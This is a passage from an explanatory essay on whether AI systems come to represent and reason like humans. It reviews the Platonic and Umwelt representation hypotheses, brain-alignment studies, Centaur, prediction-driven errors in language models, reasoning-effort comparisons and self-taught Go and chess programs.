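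Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also points out that the case for convergence assumes a one-to-one match, and adds that representations cannot converge to the world's statistics because those statistics are not a representation. This last objection is partly about wording, since networks could still converge on one way of representing the statistics. The information lost between pictures and words is a more serious problem. Huh and colleagues reply that two networks' representations should converge as far as the information shared by their data allows. In a small test, more detailed captions did bring language models' representations closer to those of vision networks.

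The idea works well for colour. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often colour words occur together in text, and again from how often colours occur together in photographs. Both sets of estimates resembled the similarities that people perceive.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision networks processed the pictures and language models the captions. For each item, the researchers listed the ten nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the ten other items whose lists of numbers were closest. If two of the ten appear in both lists, the item scores 0.2. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

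$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours listed for each item, and the numerator is the number of item i's neighbours that networks X and Y share. Two unrelated networks would still share some neighbours by chance. Each of the ten neighbours in one network's list has a 10 in 1,023 probability of appearing in the other's, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01.

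Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the similarity score reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but means that the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also found that, among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

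The result for vision and language depends on the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used a million items instead of 1,024 and found a much weaker link between a language model's ability and its closeness to vision networks. The two kinds of network also shared fewer nearest neighbours, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of that drop to the size of the set. Among 1,024 pictures, a beagle's ten nearest neighbours might be dogs of any breed. Among a million, they might be other beagles in the same pose, which a caption would rarely mention. Both results make sense if vision and language networks agree on broad categories but not on fine detail.

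According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend continues in newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative. But a vision network and a language model agree much less than two vision networks or two language models do.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can also seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two, width and depth, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

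Width is how many numbers a layer produces for each item. It matters most for measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' tables of similarities between all pairs of items. With many numbers and few items, some patterns will match by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. This ratio went up to 8 in the Wikipedia comparison. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

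Depth, the number of layers in a network, can inflate the similarity score between two networks. Researchers usually do not know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores produced by chance will usually be higher than the best of 20.

The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets the caption of some other picture. This removes any real correspondence but leaves width and depth unchanged. The researchers then search all the layer pairs again for the best score, and repeat the process with many different shuffles. They take as a threshold, τ, a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale the real score s:

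$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14, so it hardly changes. A score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 falls to 0.09.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
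|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape of the two spaces | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close to which | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in overall similarity therefore came from the networks' width and depth, but the match in neighbours was real. Distances did not match even between close items, since a version of CKA that counts only very similar items showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which. They present it as a refinement, because two networks that matched in every respect would also have the same neighbours.

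*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each network, it joins all 1,024 items with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two networks share. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to rise with ability. It correlated at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs.

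The researchers then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the networks. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the tree score fell to 35% of its original value and the neighbour score to 39%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to 5 to 6%. A stricter test must lower the scores, but more capable models also lost most of their advantage, which is the more important finding.

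There is good evidence that distances do not converge, but the minimum spanning tree is only partly a global measure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the links in the tree. That may be one reason the two scores rise and fall together so closely. The safest reading is that vision and language networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

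### Comparing networks with brains

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out the prediction that larger and more capable networks should match brain activity better if brains also approximate the Platonic representation. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that they do. They used functional MRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity, from four people looking at photographs. They compared these scans with 594 vision networks, which processed the same photographs, and 36 language models, which processed captions. The match with the brain, measured by CKA, correlated with benchmark performance at 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks. Performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain match among the language models and 28% among the vision networks.

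Shen and colleagues also tracked some networks during training. In language models, the match with the brain levelled off after about 10% of the training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their maximum. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance, and they call the result convergent evolution, by analogy with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates.

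But networks may not need to become brain-like to perform well, even though they become brain-like first. A network probably learns early which things go together, and this could improve both its match with the brain and its later performance. To show that becoming brain-like is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it in a network and see whether the network performed worse. Width may also explain some of the correlation, because better models tend to be wider. This effect should be smaller here than in the Wikipedia comparison, since the study had nearly 25,000 responses from each person. The people in the scanner were only looking at pictures, so the figure of 0.89 is little evidence of how brains and language models handle conversation or reasoning.

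*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, which was to predict the response of each small patch of brain tissue from a vision network's representations and test the predictions on new images. In some higher visual areas, the median network reached about 60% of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given how much the scans vary when a person sees the same image again. Networks that matched the brain better also tended to recognise objects more accurately and to have representations closer to those of the most accurate network.

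In recordings from monkeys, by contrast, the most accurate networks are not the best at predicting brain activity. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) examines how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose. The studies differ in species, recording method and measure of similarity, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But if capability itself made networks brain-like, their match to the brain should not decline in either species.

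Measures of brain alignment may also fail to distinguish more brain-like networks from less brain-like ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that networks that differ in many ways get similar scores.

### What 162 vision networks share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what vision networks have in common as well as how much. They gave 162 networks 22,248 photographs of objects and broke down each network's image similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension is a property that some images have more of than others, such as being food or being red. The researchers then scored all 8,100 dimensions for universality. A score of 0 means that a dimension reappears in other networks no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that every network has it.

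The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Human raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of these universal dimensions grouped images by a concept, such as animals or household objects. The dimensions that networks share seem to represent mainly what things are, and less often details of colour, texture and viewpoint.

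Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting brain activity and human choices. Universality correlated at 0.74 with how well a network predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, and at 0.76 with how well it predicted which of three images people picked as the odd one out. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the less universal half predicted 37%, while guessing would get 33%. This suggests that the shared dimensions are more human-like, but on their own they predict human judgements only modestly.

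Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete". Network-specific dimensions contributed as much to a network's overall similarities as universal ones did. Universality also barely correlated with a network's size (0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04), which fits poorly with an account that attributes convergence to capacity and competence. But the two studies measured different things. Huh and colleagues compared strong vision networks with other strong ones, while Mahner and colleagues compared every network with all the others, including the weak ones.

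### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Biologists use the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but they cannot see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that every system represents the part of the world that its constraints make important, so two systems develop similar representations where their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and training objective.

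Human influence on training data and network design could explain why networks resemble each other and us, without assuming a single best representation. People took the photographs that vision networks learn from and named the categories. Common designs also borrow from the brain, for example by processing images in a hierarchy of stages. Bosch and colleagues conclude that researchers may have found one cluster of similar systems because they have hardly looked outside it. Huh and colleagues concede that the wish to build AI that mimics people could itself produce human-like representations. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks were mostly trained on tasks that people find useful.

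Researchers disagree mainly about the remaining differences. Huh and colleagues adapt Tolstoy's line about happy families to say that all strong models are alike, while "each weak model is weak in its own way". On that view, differences are errors that should shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are systematic and useful. They cite the mantis shrimp, which has 16 types of light receptor while humans have three, and the brain region for recognising written words that develops when people learn to read.

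The comparison between species is weak evidence against Huh and colleagues, whose claim is about systems with ample capacity and data, which a bee or a shrimp lacks. Bosch and colleagues think that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not see the world as we do, but no one has tested this prediction. Systematic differences between people and artificial networks are more relevant.

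### Texture and adversarial examples

One such difference is texture bias. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one cue or the other, people went by shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard network. Such mistakes are systematic, because the network relies on texture that people mostly ignore.

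Training can reverse the bias toward texture. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same design on images repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, it chose shape 81% of the time. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a very large vision network chose shape 87% of the time. Huh and colleagues could cite the Google result as a sign that differences disappear with scale. The Geirhos result fits the Umwelt account better, because only the training data changed, not the network's size.

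Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. An altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to us, but the network labels it a cat. Many researchers treated this as a malfunction until Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data.

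Their main experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each photograph they picked a label at random and altered the image imperceptibly until a network gave it that label. They then put the altered image into a new training set under the new label, so a photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, about nine in ten labels in this set were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on this set correctly classified 63% of ordinary photographs, where random guessing would get 10%. The alterations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, although people do not use them.

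Separately trained networks tend to pick up the same patterns, which helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Networks can therefore converge with each other, and on real patterns in their data, without converging with us, so similarity among networks is not enough to show that they resemble brains. However, in 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that such alterations also slightly influence people's choices when they have to say which of two images looks more like a cat.

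### How to tell the two accounts apart

The most direct test, which Bosch and colleagues recommend, would be to train networks under constraints very different from ours. Researchers could train some on bat-like sonar and tasks that matter to a bat, then make them steadily more capable. Their representations should become more like those of human-centred networks and human brains if the Platonic hypothesis is right, and form a separate cluster if the Umwelt hypothesis is right.

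A failure to converge would be hard to interpret, however, because Huh and colleagues expect networks to agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information. Sonar carries no information about colour, so a sonar network that did not represent colour would not be evidence against their hypothesis. It would be fairer to give two networks the same data and vary only their tasks.

Mahner and colleagues included 25 networks that had the same design and training images but were each trained on a different visual task. Average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across types of task, and was highest for networks trained to recognise objects or scenes. The median for all 162 networks was 0.22. Tasks clearly shape representations, as Bosch and colleagues would expect, but each of these networks learned only one task, and the Platonic hypothesis is about networks that learn many.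 *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. It finds some convergence among networks that learn the same environment, though their architecture limits how far they converge.

A better experiment would train pairs of networks on the same rich data, giving one a wide range of human tasks and the other an equally wide range of tasks that no human needs to do. If the difference between their representations kept shrinking towards zero as both became more capable, that would favour Huh and colleagues. If it levelled off, and the difference in tasks predicted what remained, that would favour Bosch and colleagues.

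### Why shared representations would not be enough

Even if networks and brains had identical representations, they might reason differently. The comparisons described here measure how a system responds to one picture or caption at a time, whereas reasoning is a series of steps. Two people with the same grasp of numbers can multiply 25 by 16 differently, one in columns on paper and the other by noticing that it equals 100 times 4. Marr's algorithmic level includes processes as well as representations, but similarity scores measure only the representations.

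*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that two systems may have similar structure without representing the same thing. For example, many European cities would have similar neighbours whether ranked by latitude or by average temperature, although one ranking represents position and the other heat. The paper suggests that strengthening the hypothesis would require analysing representations in terms of the tasks a system performs.

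Goals are even less dependent on representations. If Deep Blue's programmers had reversed the sign of every score it gave to a chess position, it would have represented each position in the same way but played to lose. A doctor and a poisoner need the same knowledge of which doses are dangerous. An AI with human-like representations might be better at predicting what people want, but whether it did what they wanted would depend on what its training had rewarded.

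## Does learning from human data make AI reason like a human?

A language model learns first from what people wrote and then from rewards for good results, and the two stages push its reasoning in different directions. In pretraining, the model gets credit for completing "we only use ten per cent of our" with "brain", because people often repeat that myth, but reinforcement learning on biology questions would penalise it for answering as if the myth were true.

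A model trained to predict human text can learn people's faulty reasoning as well as their false beliefs. For example, many people accept this argument because its conclusion is true: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would prove that cats, which also need water, are flowers. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models also judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable.

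Reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for sounding human unless developers add a reward for it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model made by rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its written reasoning switched between languages and was hard to read. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance.

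### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) describes Centaur, an attempt to make a model behave like a person. Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. In these, 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning categories. The model was trained to predict each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far.

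Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured its errors with the formula

$$\text{score}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

where T is the number of choices and p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the real choice a probability of 64%.

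The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, another added a third option to a choice between two, and a third used logic questions from a law school admission test. The table gives the scores, with the typical probabilities in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
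|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

Perhaps most surprisingly, even without any training on these experiments, Llama predicted people's behavior almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for each task. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the psychologists' models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such models to each individual, but here the models had to predict people whose data they hadn't been fitted to.

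Namazova and colleagues also object that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. Most people stick with the first machine for a while and then switch. A rule that repeats the person's last choice will predict nearly all of their moves, but if it plays by itself it will never switch. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at prediction, but its switching was closer to what was expected.

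The two groups disagree about how Centaur behaves on another gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect of having more turns. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it also made many more errors than people do, both sticking to old rules and losing track of the right one.

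In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur needs task instructions to predict people's choices. They replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four experiments, apparently because a person's earlier choices reveal a lot about the next one. It did better with the real instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions.

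Centaur's memory is also unlike ours. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, while most people can repeat about seven. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) concludes that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar case using the spaceship game. Some players plan by working out where each ship is likely to go, and others repeat whatever was rewarded before. Centaur reproduces this mix of strategies but has no explicit mechanism for the planning that psychological theory proposes. It could still have learned to plan this way, since a network can learn a method that nobody built into it, but reproducing the mix doesn't show that it did.

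Centaur is good evidence that training on human data can produce human-like predictions, even in some tasks a model has not seen. It is weaker evidence about the models people use every day, because their developers do not train them to copy the choices of experimental subjects.

### When predicting people makes a model less like them

Pretraining differs somewhat from imitating a person because the model learns to predict text by millions of people, which no human reader can do well. A model that keeps improving at this will therefore eventually stop resembling a human reader.

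People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare the probability a language model assigns to each word with the time people spend reading it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that in early studies, models that were better at predicting text matched human reading times more closely, but that this relationship reversed from about 2022. The best predictors now match people worse than some weaker models do.

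Oh and Linzen attribute the difference between language models and human readers to memory. A child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Such a model easily completes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", a word that surprises many readers. It can also recall a word from thousands of words earlier. It has only mild trouble with "The old man the boat", a sentence that makes most people stop and start again because they first take "man" for a noun. The model may be able to track both readings at once.

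Prediction also gives models weaknesses that people do not share. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argued that a model trained to predict text will favour probable answers even when probability is irrelevant. They derived this from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

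The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the question, and the second is how common that answer is in text generally. Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 words. Based on its counting alone, 29 is five times as probable as 30, but 30 appears ten times as often in its training data. Multiplying the two factors makes 30 twice as probable as the correct answer. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this kind of mistake.

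The best-known test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same simple rule decodes every letter, whatever the message says. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

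People are also influenced by what they expect, which is why they miss misprints. A person decoding a cipher would find an ordinary sentence easier than an unusual one, since they could guess some of the words. But GPT-4 was also much better at decoding text when each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet than when it had been shifted 12, though the two are about equally hard for someone counting letters. The shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

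Training with rewards for correct answers reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks until the researchers made the tasks harder. Even where its accuracy was the same, it sometimes needed far more reasoning for the rare version. For example, when asked to form acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, it was right 99.9% of the time but wrote much more before answering.

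OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and much stronger models have followed. The cipher results therefore show a kind of mistake that pretraining can cause, but they don't measure how often current models make it.

### Do reasoning models find the same problems hard?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens with the time people took to solve the same problems, using seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to coloured-grid puzzles of the type Chollet designed. Problems that took people longer also took DeepSeek-R1 more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between tokens and time averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem, and that the correlation between average tokens and average time across the different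 kinds was 0.97.

Nobody designed the models to spend more effort on the problems that take people longer. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that developers "don't care if they do it like humans", and she finds the convergence striking. The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven data points. Within each kind of problem, the correlation is 0.57, which means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in the model's effort.

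The likeness seems to depend more on reward than on imitation. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned by copying the written reasoning of models trained with rewards. These smaller models still produced long chains of reasoning, but their average correlation with the time humans took was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals. This counts against the simple view that human data makes models human-like and reward makes them alien. A model that learns by trial and error may discover that hard problems need more steps, while one that copies can learn the style of long reasoning without learning when to use it.

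But two systems can need more effort on the same problems while using different methods. A mechanical calculator also needs more turns of its handle to multiply by a longer number, yet it does not do arithmetic the way a schoolchild does. De Varda and colleagues have said, in reply to critics, that the similarity does not show that models and people use the same algorithm.

Vankov and colleagues doubt that the length of a model's reasoning reflects real effort. They changed how much an OpenAI reasoning model wrote, and in one condition removed its reasoning entirely. The model's accuracy barely changed on five of the six kinds of problem they tested. They suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data contains longer solutions to them.

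Hu and Wang reply that the model's use of tokens follows human difficulty too closely to be just a habit of writing. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic, the harder version produced more tokens. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when the sum was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger of the two models tested showed the same pattern. They also found that the effort setting hardly affects how much the models write on arithmetic, so changing it is a weak test. The condition with no reasoning is harder to explain away, because if a model can solve most of the problems without writing anything, the length of what it writes may reflect their difficulty even though the writing isn't what solves them.

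Later studies have had mixed results. Davidson's *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation* (2025) found that reasoning length in three leading models predicted how long people took to make content moderation decisions. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words, which have no meaning to reason about, and found a match in OpenAI's o4-mini but no general match across reasoning models.

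### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Errors are a better test of whether AI reasons like a human than correct answers are, because two very different methods can both reach the right answer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people and eight language models a set of 160 short puzzles. Each described the beginning and end of a story and offered two explanations of what happened in between. People chose the official answer 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. On items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, people chose the official answer 48.7% of the time.

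Arthur takes this as a sign that models and people reason in similar ways, but flawed test items could be a simpler explanation for some of it. People were split almost evenly on the items that the models failed, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those items may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, as Ying and colleagues found in other tests of common sense. To show that models share a human mistake, researchers need questions with a clear answer that most people get wrong.

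The same study gives little support to the idea that reward makes models' effort human-like. After controlling for puzzle length, the correlation between the number of tokens a model used and the time people took was 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 was too small to be reliable.

Psychologists also know of tasks that people do worse on when they think carefully. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested AI models on six of these tasks, and reasoning step by step made the models worse on three. It did not on the other three, so a model that shares a human weakness on one task will not necessarily share the human weakness on another.

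AI agents can even be more suggestible than people. A nudge influences what people choose by changing only how the options are presented, for example by preselecting one. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that the strongest models it tested, including GPT-5, needed extra reasoning just to resist nudges about as well as people, who are themselves easily nudged. When GPT-5 faced a preselected option, even low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning cost more than 100 times as much. So a model can share a human bias but have it more strongly than people do, and developers can reduce it if they are willing to pay for more reasoning.

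### Go and chess without human games

Language models learn from both imitation and reward, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Board games allow a cleaner comparison, because a program can learn to play from human games, from playing itself, or from both.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose its 37th move in the second game only once in 10,000 times, and commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

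AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, learned without any human games, starting from random play. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead from each position to find better moves. The network was then trained to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

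The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within a day and eventually became far stronger.

AlphaGo Zero's play resembled human play in some ways. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, although it later switched to some variations that professionals rarely played. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a simple chasing pattern that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

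Self-taught programs also have weaknesses that no good human player would have. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, largely by getting it to form a circular group of stones and then capturing the group. The opponent otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the technique and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

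AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from the rules alone. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its internal activity encoded many ideas that people use, such as king safety and the balance of material. The game itself seems to make these ideas useful to any learner.

Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for ideas that people did not already have. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, they searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that explained its choice of one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and if another network could learn it from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played. All four then did better on new positions than they had on the first set.

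The experiment was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The result shows that human players can understand some of AlphaZero's concepts that are foreign to them, but not that people could understand everything it has learned, because the researchers had already discarded any concept that a second network could not learn.

People can also become more like AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo appeared, the players made markedly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. If people learn from AI, some of the remaining differences between them may shrink without AI becoming more human.

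### Is imitation losing its influence?

Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning than they did when reasoning models first appeared. DeepSeek said it spent about $294,000 turning its base model into R1, roughly a twentieth of what it had spent training the base model. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning's influence may not grow in line with its share of the spending, because it can only strengthen something the model has already tried. If a pretrained model would use some non-human method once in a billion attempts, it will probably never try that method during training and be rewarded for it. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models given many attempts at a problem could solve as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning, or more. Reinforcement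 learning had mostly made good solutions more frequent rather than adding new ones. Their experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning, so longer training might go further.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect imitation to matter much less in future. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that AI cannot go far beyond human knowledge by copying it, and that developers are running out of good human data. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. Their example is DeepMind's mathematical system AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more.

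They also think it unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. They say a system that learned to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, while one from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get past the assumptions of its time, either system would have had to make predictions, act on them and observe what happened.

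One reply is that people still choose the goals, build the tools and decide what counts as success. Silver and Sutton partly accept this. They suggest users could set a goal, such as getting fitter, and the system could learn which measurements, such as heart rate or hours of sleep, to use as rewards. The user's satisfaction would correct its choice of measurements. But they object to people judging an action before anyone has seen its effects, because a system that has to please an expert cannot discover an idea the expert underrates.

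Human goals influence which abilities an AI system acquires, but they leave it a lot of freedom in how it reasons. People invented Go and its rules, yet AlphaGo Zero learned to play in ways that people did not. Human tools restrict a system's reasoning somewhat more, because an agent that has to use websites, programming languages and written instructions will divide its work into steps that suit those tools.

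The way a model's answers are graded may constrain its reasoning more than anything else, and grading differs by subject. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, so reward in those fields can favour methods that no person would use. Developers have no such check for whether an apology is sincere or a eulogy is moving, so they rely on human ratings, or on models trained to predict them, which reward a system for agreeing with people. If the use of reinforcement learning keeps growing, models could become less human-like in mathematics while staying close to human judgement on taste and manners.

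## Must human cognition be understood before machines can match it?

Nobody can yet explain in detail how a brain follows a conversation or thinks of a joke. Some critics of AI argue that engineers have to understand what they are building, and conclude that nobody can build a machine that matches the brain. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) finds an early form of such doubts in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

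The Analytical Engine could only follow steps that someone had written down. A network that learns depends less on such instructions. Nobody at Google DeepMind knew how to instruct AlphaGo to play move 37, which surprised commentators during its match with Lee Sedol. Anyone who argues that human cognition must be understood first therefore also has to claim that learning cannot make up for what developers do not understand.

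### A worm and a microchip

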